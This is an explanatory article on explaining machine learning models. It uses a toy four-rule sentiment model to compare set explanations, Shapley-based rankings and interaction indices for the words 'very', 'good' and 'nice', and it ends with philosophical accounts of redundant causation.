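# Word importance when words interact: "very", "good" and "nice" in a sentiment model

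## The four-rule sentiment model and its two explanations

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model by crediting it to parts of the input. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the attribution might identify the applicant's income, and when a medical model analyzes a scan, it might mark a patch of tissue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the user's question as which features mattered and by how much. A *feature* is any part of the input that can receive importance. In text, features are usually words, and the explanation is a group of words, a ranking of them, or a number for each.

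Such explanations are hard to check because nobody fully knows how a large neural network arrives at its outputs. One way round this is to explain a model small enough to understand completely. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) presents one with four rules, and *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), by the same group, returns to it. This sentiment model takes a piece of text, here a film review, and returns a number for how favourable the text is.

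1. If the text contains "very good", return 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

The sentence to explain is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." It contains "very good", so the score is 0.9.

In the 2020 version, the scale runs from −1 (most negative) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (most positive), and a gap of 0.1 or more counts as a real difference in sentiment. The 2019 version used a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 as the worst possible review. The later scale suits the example better because a text with no opinion words scores 0, which should mean no opinion rather than the worst possible review.

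The model predicts sentiment very poorly. It gives "The movie was not very good" a score of 0.9 and "The movie was terrible" a neutral 0. Camburu and colleagues argue that it is still fairly close to what trained networks do. They point to networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, which can rely heavily on a few single words. For example, the word "sleeping" pushes them towards predicting "contradiction".

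### Taking words away

The usual way to find out what a word contributes is to remove it and run the model again. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods are based on this idea. It defines each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises the results. For the four-rule model, the behaviour to analyse is the score, and removing words takes a little care. The disagreement over "very", "good" and "nice" is entirely about how to summarise the results.

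The care is needed because the method has to replace the removed feature's value with another one. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that this is true of all methods of this kind. For example, a model that expects a patient's age cannot run without one, so the method has to take an age from somewhere else, which may produce a combination of values that no real patient has.

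Removing features is easier in text, where one can either mask a word, leaving a blank in its place, or delete it and close the gap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), a doctoral thesis that works through the example at greater length, calls these occlusion and omission. Both keep the remaining words in order, but they can give different scores. For example, "The plot was very nice and good" scores 0.7 because of "nice". Masking "nice" and "and" leaves "very" and "good" apart, so the score is 0.6. Deleting the same two words creates "very good", a phrase the reviewer never wrote, and the score is 0.9.

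In the sentence about the movie, "very" comes directly before "good", so masking and deletion always give the same score. Camburu notes that, for trained networks, a text with words masked or deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the resulting importance values unreliable. The four-rule model avoids this problem because its rules give a definite score for any string of words.

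### The eight scores

The sentence has ten words, and each can be kept or removed, which gives 1,024 versions. Seven of the words ("the", "movie", "was" twice, "in", "fact" and "it") appear in no rule, and none of them comes between "very" and "good", so removing them never changes the score. The score depends only on which of "very", "good" and "nice" are kept, so there are eight combinations to consider.

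Let v(S) be the score the model returns when only the words in the set S are kept. Sarpong and Commey use the same notation and call v a value function. The values of v for this sentence are below, with the seven idle words left out.

| Words kept | Rule that applies | Score v |
|---|---|---|
| none | no match | 0 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.6 |
| "very" | no match | 0 |
| "nice" | "nice" | 0.7 |
| "good" and "very" | "very good" | 0.9 |
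| "good" and "nice" | "nice" | 0.7 |
| "very" and "nice" | "nice" | 0.7 |
| all three | "very good" | 0.9 |

These eight scores are certain because they don't depend on sampling or a training run, and anyone can check each row against the rules in a few seconds. Removing words from this sentence can't produce any other scores.

### Two explanations of one score

Which words, then, explain the 0.9?

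One answer is the set {"very", "good"}. The sentence contains the phrase "very good", so the top rule applies whatever the other words are. This is a *joint explanation* because it groups the two words that produce the score together. It does not include "nice".

The other answer, an *ordered explanation*, ranks "good" first, then "nice", then "very". It conflicts with the set because it places "nice", which is outside the set, above "very", which is inside it. Camburu and colleagues motivate the ranking by considering what happens as words are removed. Without "good", the sentence still scores 0.7 because of "nice", not "very". Without "good" and "nice", it scores 0. On this view, "nice" contributes more to the score than "very" does.

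Each answer comes from an established family of methods. The set comes from methods that look for a minimal sufficient subset, which is a smallest group of words that gives the original score by itself. The ranking comes from methods based on Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over the different orders of adding the words.

In 2019 Camburu and colleagues used "feature-selection" for the set and "feature-additivity" for the ranking. (Their text once credits the ranking to feature-selection, evidently by mistake, since their own figure has the labels the right way round.) Camburu's thesis uses better names, chosen to get away from surface differences such as one method printing a set and the other printing decimals. A *pointwise explanation* gives the features that the model used on this input alone. A *neighbourhood explanation* gives the average importance of each feature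 across the input and its near variants, which here are the eight rows of the table. The two explanations differ in whether "nice" counts for anything in a sentence that also contains "very good".

The two kinds of explanation often agree. For "The movie was good." both identify only "good", and they also agree on any other text that contains just one of the model's three phrases. Camburu and colleagues think this frequent agreement helped to hide the difference, as did the habit of testing both families of methods on the same artificial datasets against a single list of correct features. Those datasets happened to suit both kinds of explanation, but the researchers who ran the comparisons did not mention this, and a reader could easily conclude that every prediction has one true explanation that every method is meant to find.

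### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Camburu and colleagues call both answers ground-truth explanations. This sounds contradictory partly because people use "ground truth" for at least three things: what produced the data, what the model computes, and how important each word is.

Researchers who build test cases for explanation methods now explicitly separate the process that generated the data from what the model computes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the correct label from those that influence the model's output, whether or not they should, and uses the latter as its ground truth. One of its test models classifies time series derived from the outlines of cartoon birds, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of only 0.63. The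 model can still serve as a test case because removing a wing from the bird changes the model's output by a definite amount, even when the model misclassifies the bird.

*AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a network can reach 100% accuracy on a dataset designed around certain features and still have learned to use others. Oh therefore runs tests first on the mathematical functions that generated the data and then on models fitted to that data. Oh's method labels the role each feature plays in a prediction, and on the fitted models its labels matched the generating logic in 95% of cases. The other 5% could be errors of the method or places where the model had learned something else, so it helps to have both tests.

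Some researchers think fidelity to the model is the wrong goal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, however, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. An explanation that is true to the model therefore gives age some importance, and a doctor who sees it may well conclude, wrongly, that age has something to do with the disease. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) had earlier argued that the right choice between the two depends on the application, and that credit scoring and biological discovery call for different choices.

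That dispute matters a good deal for medicine, but it cannot explain the disagreement about "very", "good" and "nice". Nobody trained the four-rule model, so there is no dataset for an explanation to be true to. Reviewers' actual opinions are also irrelevant. For "The movie was not very good", an explanation that names "very" and "good" is correct about the model, even if the model gets the review's sentiment wrong. Camburu calls this property faithfulness and distinguishes it from correctness, which concerns good reasons for the right answer to the task. In this example, a *ground-truth explanation* is one that is correct about the model itself.

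There is also no dispute about what the model computes, since the four rules specify it. On this sentence, the program finds "very good", returns 0.9 and stops without checking for "nice". A reader might conclude that the rules settle the importance of each word as well, and that "nice" can't be part of the explanation.

This argument has some merit, but it depends on a detail of the code. The model could be rewritten to check for all three phrases and return the highest score among those it finds, or 0 if it finds none. The new program would agree with the old one on every text, but it would check for "nice", find it, and discard its score of 0.7. If a word's importance depended on which checks the program ran, two models with identical outputs would need different explanations. Many researchers want to rule that out. Sarpong and Commey list the requirement that such models get the same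 explanation, called implementation invariance, among the standard axioms of the field. One can reject the axiom, and a programmer looking for a bug probably should. The set {"very", "good"} can be justified without the argument from the code, since those two words are enough for 0.9 in both programs.

So the eight scores don't settle how important each word is until someone defines "important". People who build benchmarks do choose a definition, sometimes without much comment. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part of the input as the drop in the model's output when that part alone is removed. For the sentence about the movie, this gives "very" 0.2, "good" 0.2 and "nice" 0. The definition is sensible, and its results agree with the set. But it uses only four rows of the table, those for the full sentence and the three versions with one word missing. It ignores the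 scores of 0.7 for "nice" alone and 0 for "very" alone.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) states such a choice more openly. Its benchmark has 50 features in ten groups of five, and the features within a group can be so strongly correlated that they are nearly interchangeable. The benchmark defines each feature's true importance as one fifth of its group's weight. The paper immediately adds that if a model uses only one of two correlated features, an explanation can legitimately give that feature the credit and the other none. Haufe and colleagues complain of a worse habit, in which researchers propose an algorithm without defining the right answer, so its output becomes the definition of importance.

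A definition of importance that suits every purpose seems unlikely. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask instead what makes a feature irrelevant. They find several answers, which disagree once features interact or duplicate one another, and they do not choose among them. One of their tests counts a feature as irrelevant only if the model's output never depends on it. "Nice" is relevant by that test, since "The movie was nice" scores 0.7 and would score 0 without the word. Under the same four rules, though, removing "nice" from the sentence that also contains "very good" does not change the score.

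Camburu and colleagues conclude that users should choose between the two explanations and should know which kind a given method supplies. That is reasonable, but it assumes that a user could have a good reason to want either one. It is easy to see why a user would want the set, but the reason to want a ranking that puts "nice" above "very" is less obvious and depends on how the three words combine.

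## Words that matter only together: "very" and "good"

"Very" scores 0 by itself in the four-rule model, but it raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9 when "good" follows it. Two words *interact* if the amount one adds to the score depends on whether the other is present.

Measuring an interaction takes four scores. Start with the score for both words, subtract the score for the first alone and the score for the second alone, and add back the score for neither. With "nice" removed, "very" and "good" give:

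0.9 − 0 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.3

If the two words' scores just added up, "very good" would score 0.6, so the other 0.3 comes from the combination. A negative result would mean the words score less together than the sum of their separate scores, and zero would mean the scores add up exactly.

Even this tiny model has a different interaction between "very" and "good" for each choice of the other words to keep. If "nice" stays in throughout, the four scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.2. It shrinks because removing "very" now lowers the score to 0.7 instead of 0.6.

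### An unequal partnership

"Very" adds 0 without "good" and 0.3 with it. "Good" adds 0.6 without "very" and 0.9 with it. Each word adds 0.3 more when the other is present, and the interaction measures only this increase. A reader would probably notice first that "very" depends entirely on "good" while "good" depends only partly on "very", but the interaction doesn't show this difference.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines a pure interaction as a function that returns a nonzero value only when every member of a group is present. If the four-rule model had no rule for "good" alone, "very good" would be a pure interaction with a value of 0.9.

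Several researchers have tried to measure which of two words depends more on the other. In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) use the example of "very" and "funny" in a film review, and argue that "funny" affects the influence of "very" more than the reverse. But for two single words, their formula takes the same four-score difference with the same weights in both directions, so an exact calculation must give equal values. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) also get equal values from this formula in a worked example in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Lu and colleagues estimated their values from random samples, which presumably made them unequal.

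Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, measure one feature's importance using only the combinations that contain the other. For the movie sentence, this gives "good" 0.22 when "very" is present and "very" 0.12 when "good" is present. These values do show the direction of the interaction, but the figure for "good" also includes what "good" scores without "very".

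Baniecki and colleagues work through an example close to "very good". Their function is x₁ + x₁x₂², where x₂, like "very", has no effect without x₁. Some older methods find interactions by applying an attribution method to its own output, and one of these counts a quarter of the interaction as an effect of x₂ alone. For "very good", that would give "very" 0.075 by itself, although the model returns 0 for "very" alone. It seems simpler to report 0.6 for "good", 0 for "very" and 0.3 for their interaction.

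### "Very" as a multiplier

People who built sentiment systems by hand were familiar with words like this. *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, by Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, describes SO-CAL, which uses dictionaries to look up how positive or negative each word is, then adjusts for intensification and negation. In such systems, an intensifier such as "very" typically has no score of its own, but raises the score of the word it modifies by a percentage.

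The four-rule model treats "very good" as if "very" were worth an extra 50%, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Multiplying out the formula separates the parts:

0.6 × good × (1 + 0.5 × very) = 0.6 × good + 0.3 × good × very

Each word is represented by 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The model has no term for "very" alone, only a term for "good" and a term for the product of the two words, with a coefficient of 0.3. If "good" is absent, the product is 0 even when "very" is present.

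As a multiplier, "very" would also count for or against a film depending entirely on the next word. If "depressing" scored −0.6, a 50% intensifier would take "very depressing" to −0.9, and the interaction would be −0.3.

The comparison only goes so far, because a real intensifier works on many words and the four-rule model has "very" in one phrase. "Very nice" scores 0.7, exactly what "nice" scores. (A general 50% rule would give it 1.05, which is off the scale.)

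### Dividing the score into dividends

Three words form three pairs, and each pair has one interaction when the third word is present and another when it is absent. *Dividends* are a tidier way to record this. The dividend of a set of words is the part of its score that its smaller subsets don't account for. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the names Möbius and Harsanyi dividend for it, which come from mathematics and game theory.

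The calculation starts with single words. The score is 0 when no words are present, so each word's dividend is the score it gets alone, which is 0.6 for "good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0 for "very". The next step is to calculate the dividends of pairs. "Good" and "very" together score 0.9, and their single-word dividends add up to 0.6, so the pair's dividend is the remaining 0.3. This is the interaction from the start of the section, with "nice" absent.

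The other pairs work the same way, and the full set gets whatever remains after everything else.

| Set of words | Score | Already accounted for | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "nice" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "very" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" and "very" | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| "good" and "nice" | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| "very" and "nice" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| all three | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

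The dividends sum to the sentence's score: 0.6 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.3 − 0.6 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. The −0.6 arises because "good" and "nice" partly duplicate each other.

The −0.1 is the interaction of "very" and "good" when "nice" is present (0.2) minus their interaction when it is absent (0.3). It arises even though no rule mentions all three words.

The same table gives the score of any smaller set, which is the sum of the dividends inside it. It also gives the amount a word adds to any set, which is the sum of the dividends in the enlarged set that include that word. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) works this out in general. For example, adding "very" to "good" and "nice" brings in 0 for "very" alone, 0.3 for its pair with "good", 0 for its pair with "nice" and −0.1 for all three. The total is 0.2, which matches the rise in the score from 0.7 to 0.9.

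So the dividends contain the same information as the eight scores, arranged differently. This also makes them weak as an explanation, because three words need seven dividends, and ten words that all mattered would need 1,023.

### Three meanings of "joint"

The explanation {"very", "good"} is joint, but "joint" can mean different things. It can mean that the pair is sufficient for the 0.9, which doesn't require an interaction. For example, if a model added 0.5 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice", those two words would be sufficient for 0.9 with zero interaction.

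They may instead mean that the pair has a positive interaction, which doesn't imply that the pair is sufficient. Suppose the model had another rule at the top that returned 1 for any text containing "masterpiece". If "masterpiece" were removed from "a very good film, a masterpiece", "very" and "good" would still produce their surplus of 0.3, but they would not be enough for a score of 1.

Or they may mean that "very good" is one feature. This is a decision about what to measure, and it comes before any measurement. The sentence then has two features that matter, the phrase and "nice", and the Shapley value averages over the two orders of adding them:

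- If the phrase comes first, it adds 0.9, and "nice" then adds 0.
- If "nice" comes first, it adds 0.7, and the phrase then adds 0.2.

The phrase gets the average of 0.9 and 0.2, which is 0.55, and "nice" gets the average of 0 and 0.7, which is 0.35. These sum to 0.9. Treating "very good" as a unit doesn't make the scores agree with the set explanation, even though the top rule checks for exactly that phrase. The phrase now comes first, but "nice" still gets more than a third of the credit, while the set explanation leaves it out.

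It is normal to choose units larger than the smallest pieces. Language models often split words into fragments. In an example from *Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021), the model receives "Frenetic" as "Fre", "net" and "ic". Few readers want to know how important "net" was, so the method combines the fragments into a word. It then combines words into phrases using a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar. A parse tree would normally group "very" with "good", but it wouldn't group "good" with "nice" without including the words between them.

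Each permitted group of words gets a dividend, and a phrase's score is the sum of the dividends of the groups inside it. In the example, "not really funny" scores 0.454, but its three words individually score 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453. Combining the words added only 0.001, so a high score for a phrase doesn't prove that its words interact.

The method would also have trouble with the movie sentence. Sikdar and colleagues require that combining two groups never loses importance, and they make every dividend positive by dropping its sign. "Good" and "nice" together score 0.7 in the four-rule model, much less than the 1.3 needed to meet that requirement.

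Merging words can change their total credit. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) discusses a property that rules this out for pairs. The Shapley value lacks this property, but it holds for the Banzhaf value, a related measure that gives equal weight to every combination of the other words. In the movie sentence, the Banzhaf value gives "good" 0.425 and "very" 0.125, and it gives the merged pair exactly their sum, 0.55.

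### Words that appear together, negation and word order

Whether two words interact depends on the model, not on how often they appear together in texts. "In" and "fact" appear side by side in the movie sentence and in many others, but their interaction in the four-rule model is zero because neither affects the score. "Very" and "good" would interact even if no reviewer ever used them together.

*Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) gives an example of how easily dependence between features can be confused with interaction in the model. The paper's method measures the average contribution of a whole set of features. The paper applies it to a model that adds two numbers, x₁ and x₂, without any interaction. When the numbers were independent, the pair's value was 0.061. For the same model with x₂ fixed at 1 − x₁, the value fell to 0, because the sum was then always 1 and the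 pair could never change the prediction.

Correlation between two features can also suggest that a model uses them together when it doesn't. When Oh trained models on data in which one feature was nearly a copy of another, the models relied mainly on one of the two. For models built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the other feature had no relevant effect in 72% of cases.

Negation also involves interaction, but of a different kind from "very good". If a model scores "fails" at −0.6, "never" at 0 and "never fails" at +0.5, the interaction is 0.5 − 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.1. This is positive, as it is for "very good", but "never" reverses the effect of "fails", whereas "very" only strengthens that of "good". The two cases can't be distinguished from the interaction alone. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, report a positive interaction of the reversing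 kind for "not bad" in a trained network.

The four-rule model ignores "not", so the interaction between "not" and "good" is zero, even though the two words clearly interact for an English speaker. The model therefore fails a test that Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest, in which a network needs fixing if negation doesn't show up as an interaction.

Word order also matters, although writing "very" and "good" as a set doesn't show it. "The acting was good and very funny" contains both words but not the phrase "very good". It scores 0.6, and the interaction is zero. The 0.3 is therefore specific to the positions of "very" and "good" in the movie sentence and isn't a general property of the two words.

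### How interaction indices share out the surplus

The interaction of "very" and "good" is 0.3 without "nice" and 0.2 with it. An *interaction index* is a rule for combining these values into one number for the pair. Several indices exist, and they differ in how they weight the contexts and in whether the results have to sum to the score.

The Shapley interaction index is the oldest interaction measure that explanation researchers commonly use. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a way to compute it. Applied here, their method fuses "very" and "good" into one item, puts that item and "nice" in random order, and measures the two words' interaction when the fused item is added. Half the time, "nice" has not been added yet and the interaction is 0.3. The other half, it is 0.2. The index is the average, +0.25. *GRALIS* (2026) gives an equivalent formula in terms of dividends, which adds half the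 dividend of all three words to the pair's own dividend: 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25.

For single words the index equals the Shapley value, and the Shapley values of the three words already sum to 0.9, so this +0.25 is not part of the 0.9. Tsai and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They point to examples in which the model's score stays bounded but the sum of the index over all sets keeps growing as features are added.

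Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to fix it. The user sets a maximum group size, here two. Each single word gets its score alone, so "good" gets 0.6, "nice" 0.7 and "very" 0. For each pair, the method puts the three words in random order, without fusing any, and measures the pair's interaction in the presence of the words that come before both members. The interaction between "very" and "good" is 0.3 without "nice" and 0.2 with it. "Nice" comes before both in a third of the orders, so the pair gets two thirds of 0.3 plus one third of 0.2, or about 0.27. The values for the single words and all three pairs sum to 0.9.

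Faith-Shap fits values to single words and pairs so that their sums come as close as possible to the model's scores, with an exact match required for the full sentence and for no words at all. It gives the pair 0.25, like the Shapley interaction index, but its values do sum to 0.9. "Very" alone gets about 0.017, although the model scores it 0. Faith-Shap misses the scores for all three single words and all three pairs by about 0.017 each, while Shapley-Taylor matches the single words exactly but misses each pair by about 0.033.

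The choice of index hardly matters for three words, where all these indices start from the same 0.3 and differ only in what they do with the −0.1, but it matters more in larger problems. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that takes at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and every pair subtracts 0.2 for possible friction, so with all 11 at work the payoff is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a value of 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which is much closer to the 1 and −0.2 in the setup. Valuing a member by what it does alone works well for "very", which does nothing without "good", but not for a worker who needs only one of ten colleagues.

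The joint Shapley values of Harris and colleagues measure something different. Words can arrive singly or in groups, and a group's value is what it adds, on average, to the words already there. With groups of up to two words, "very" and "good" get 0.161 and "good" and "nice" get 0.167. The second pair gets the higher value, even though it scores only 0.7 by itself, because adding it to "very" raises the score from 0 to 0.9. Harris and colleagues present their measure as complementary to interaction indices, and on this sentence neither should be used in place of the other.

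Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, think that most indices don't separate how strongly words interact from how the words affect the prediction. Their example is "bad" and "awful" in a negative review. The two words overlap in meaning, so together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. Their interaction is therefore positive, and an index that reports it as the pair's contribution makes the words appear to raise the score when they actually lower it.

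The Archipelago method calculates the strength of an interaction separately from the contribution of the group of words. To find the strength, it measures the interaction with all other words present and again with them removed, then averages the squares of the two values. For "very" and "good", this gives (0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065. To find the contribution, it scores the group with all other words removed, which gives "very good" the full 0.9.

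Archipelago never picks out "very" and "good" as a pair, so it doesn't give a numerical version of the set explanation. It merges interacting pairs that share a word, and "good" also interacts with "nice", with a strength of 0.425, so all three words end up in one group with a contribution of 0.9. A threshold high enough to keep only the strongest pair would group "good" with "nice" and leave out "very". Separating strength from contribution is a good idea, but it isn't enough to find the phrase that the top rule tests for.

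### Labels for how a word acts

None of these numbers tells a user in plain terms what a word is doing in the sentence. Oh's taxonomy tries to supply that by comparing two effects of each feature. The standalone effect is what the feature adds when everything else has been replaced. The in-context effect is how much the output drops when only that feature is replaced. The difference between them is the interaction of the feature with everything else. Each feature then gets one of six labels:

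- **Inactive**: neither effect is large enough to matter.
- **Standalone**: the two effects are about the same.
- **Amplified**: the other features make the effect stronger.
- **Redundant**: the effect is weaker in context because the other features can largely replace it.
- **Gated**: the effect is weaker in context and nothing replaces it, for instance because a condition it depends on is missing.
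- **Reversed**: the effect changes direction.

Oh's example shows why the interaction alone is not enough. One model returns 1 if either of two inputs is above 0.5, and another returns 1 only if both are. Removed inputs are replaced with random values between 0 and 1. In the first model, with both inputs high, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. In the second, with one input high and the other low, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The interaction is the same even though each input is redundant in the first case, while the low input blocks the effect of the high one in the second.

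In a benchmark, Oh trained three kinds of model on functions with known logic and tried to recover the role of one feature. Rules that used only the feature's own value and its interaction value identified nearly all amplified, reversed and standalone cases, but never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, and were right about half the time overall. Oh's labels were right in 86–88% of cases. Their accuracy was lowest for redundant features (74%) and gated features (76%).

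These results are due more to the labelling rules than to Oh's way of estimating the effects. When Oh applied the same rules to ordinary Shapley interaction values, accuracy was 88–91%. The existing indices were slightly better at finding which pairs interact in trained models, with a precision of 0.91–0.95 against 0.86–0.91 for Oh's method. The labels also depend on the threshold for how large an effect must be to count. With a very low threshold, agreement with the true functions fell to 60–70%, because small irregularities in the trained models looked like interactions.

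On real data, the labels did add information to the values from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Oh compared pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values and found that 45–57% of the pairs had different labels, depending on the dataset. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking raised the prediction a good deal by itself, but the size of its effect depended on body-mass index. The other features increased the effect of smoking by an average of about $7,200 for smokers with an index of 30 or more, and reduced it by about $8,800 for those below 30.

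The taxonomy is easy to apply to the movie sentence if replacing a word means removing it and only effects above 0.1 count.

| Word | Effect alone | Effect in the sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | 0 | 0.2 | amplified |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.2 | redundant |
| "nice" | 0.7 | 0 | redundant |

"Amplified" suits "very" well. Surprisingly, "good" is labeled redundant, even though it is half of the phrase that produces the 0.9. Removing "good" lowers the score by only 0.2, because "nice" keeps it at 0.7. Without "nice", in "The movie was very good", the effect of "good" would rise from 0.6 alone to 0.9 in context, and both words would be amplified.

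## Words that stand in for each other: "nice" and "good"

The interaction between "good" and "nice" is negative, at −0.6. This is *redundancy*, where one word adds little or nothing because another already produces the score.

The −0.6 corrects a double count. The words' separate scores of 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3, but the model uses only the higher one, so the lower one has to be subtracted. The negative sign doesn't mean that "good" counts against a film that is also "nice", since adding a word never lowers the score in this example. If "very" stays in the sentence, the interaction is −0.7, because "nice" then overlaps with "very good", and 0.7 is the lower of those two scores.

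The effects of "nice" and "good" each shrink by 0.6 when the other word is present. "Good" then adds nothing to the sentence, and "nice" adds 0.1.

### Removing one word at a time

In "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", removing "nice" doesn't change the score if "good" stays, but lowers it by 0.7 if "good" is already gone. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure a word's importance by its *leave-one-out effect*, the drop in score when only that word is removed. This effect is zero for both "nice" and "movie", so it doesn't distinguish a word that has a substitute from one that never affects the score. The effects of "very", "good" and "nice" also add up to only 0.4 out of 0.9, which leaves much of the score unexplained.

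Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have the same problem when they switch off one component at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this systematically misses redundant causes, and recommends also testing the effect of activating an inactive component. For words, that means adding each one to an empty text. This test detects "nice", which scores 0.7 by itself, but misses "very", which scores 0 by itself and is detected only by the removal test.

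The two tests together can still miss a word that matters. Suppose again that the model had a top rule that returned 1 for "masterpiece". In "a very good film, a masterpiece", removing "very" changes nothing and "very" alone scores 0. But without "masterpiece", adding "very" to "good" raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9. Only testing every combination of the words is sure to find all such cases. That takes eight scores here, but Mueller notes that it is not feasible for all the components of a large network.

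### A simpler sentence with the same problem

Camburu and colleagues also apply the four rules to "The movie was good, it was actually nice." This sentence contains "nice" but not "very good", so the model scores it 0.7. The smallest set of words that gives 0.7 is {"nice"}.

Averaging each word's contribution over both orders gives a different answer. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, an average of 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.3. The averages sum to 0.7, as they should, but Camburu and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell from these numbers alone whether the model needs both words or one is redundant.

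It is easy to construct other models that give exactly the same averages:

| Model | "good" alone | "nice" alone | Both | Interaction | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 | {"nice"} |
| Simple addition | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | {"good", "nice"} |
| Mostly joint | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 | {"good", "nice"} |

All three models give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, because averaging splits the interaction equally between the two words. Averaging subtracts half of the 0.6 interaction from each word's own score in the four-rule model and adds half in the mostly joint model. If the reviewer deletes "good", however, the score drops by 0 in the first model, 0.3 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

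The set explanation separates the first model from the other two, but it doesn't show that "good" would have kept the score at 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues suggest using both explanations together. A reader could then work out that "nice" is enough and that "good" is redundant here but still informative for the model in general. This works for the four-rule model, but the last two models have the same set and the same averages, so a reader needs the interaction or the single-word scores to tell them apart.

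### Redundant, correlated and repeated words

Redundancy, like any interaction, depends on the model, not on how often the words appear together in the training data (their correlation). Even perfect correlation doesn't imply redundancy. Suppose that in some training set every favourable review contains both words and scores 0.7, and every neutral review contains neither. All three models in the table would fit this data perfectly. So would a fourth that returned 0.7 for "nice" and ignored "good", much as Oh's tree-based models often ignored one of two nearly identical features. "Good" is redundant in the first model, unused in the fourth, and needed to reach the full 0.7 in the other two. These models give different outputs only for texts that contain one word without the other.

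Mueller describes a similar difficulty inside a network. One component might detect geographical terms and another political terms, and both might make the network more likely to predict the name of a country. The two could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would show that they respond to different things.

Two copies of the same word can also stand in for each other. "A nice film with a nice cast" scores 0.7 with one "nice" or both, so removing just one doesn't change the score, and each gets an average of 0.35. "Good" and "nice" are not exact duplicates, because they have different scores and "very" strengthens only "good".

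A repeated word is not always redundant. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Jonas Mueller and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict beer ratings from reviews, then looked for the smallest groups of words that were enough for a favourable prediction about a beer's aroma. One such group was two occurrences of "amazing". By their method, neither would have been enough alone.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

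Philosophers have long argued about redundant causes because they challenge the natural idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of case. In *overdetermination*, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. In *pre-emption*, two assassins take aim at a dictator, but the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin's shot clearly killed the dictator, even though he would have died without it. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, thought that people have no such clear judgement about overdetermination.

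The four-rule model, as Camburu and colleagues wrote it, is a case of pre-emption. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the program finds "nice", returns 0.7 and never reaches the rule for "good". In *A Closer Look at Trumping*, Bernstein imagines a very similar case, in which a rock lying on the ground is programmed to fly at a window only if another rock fails to break it. The rule for "good" is the same kind of backup. In the longer sentence about the movie, the rule for "very good" pre-empts the rule for "nice" in the same way.

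The rewritten program from the first section, which looks for all three phrases and returns the highest score, is harder to classify because it completes the check for "good" before discarding its score. Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) introduced a separate category for cases like this. In the usual example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis says he used to think one cause always pre-empts another by cutting it off partway, but trumping changed his mind.

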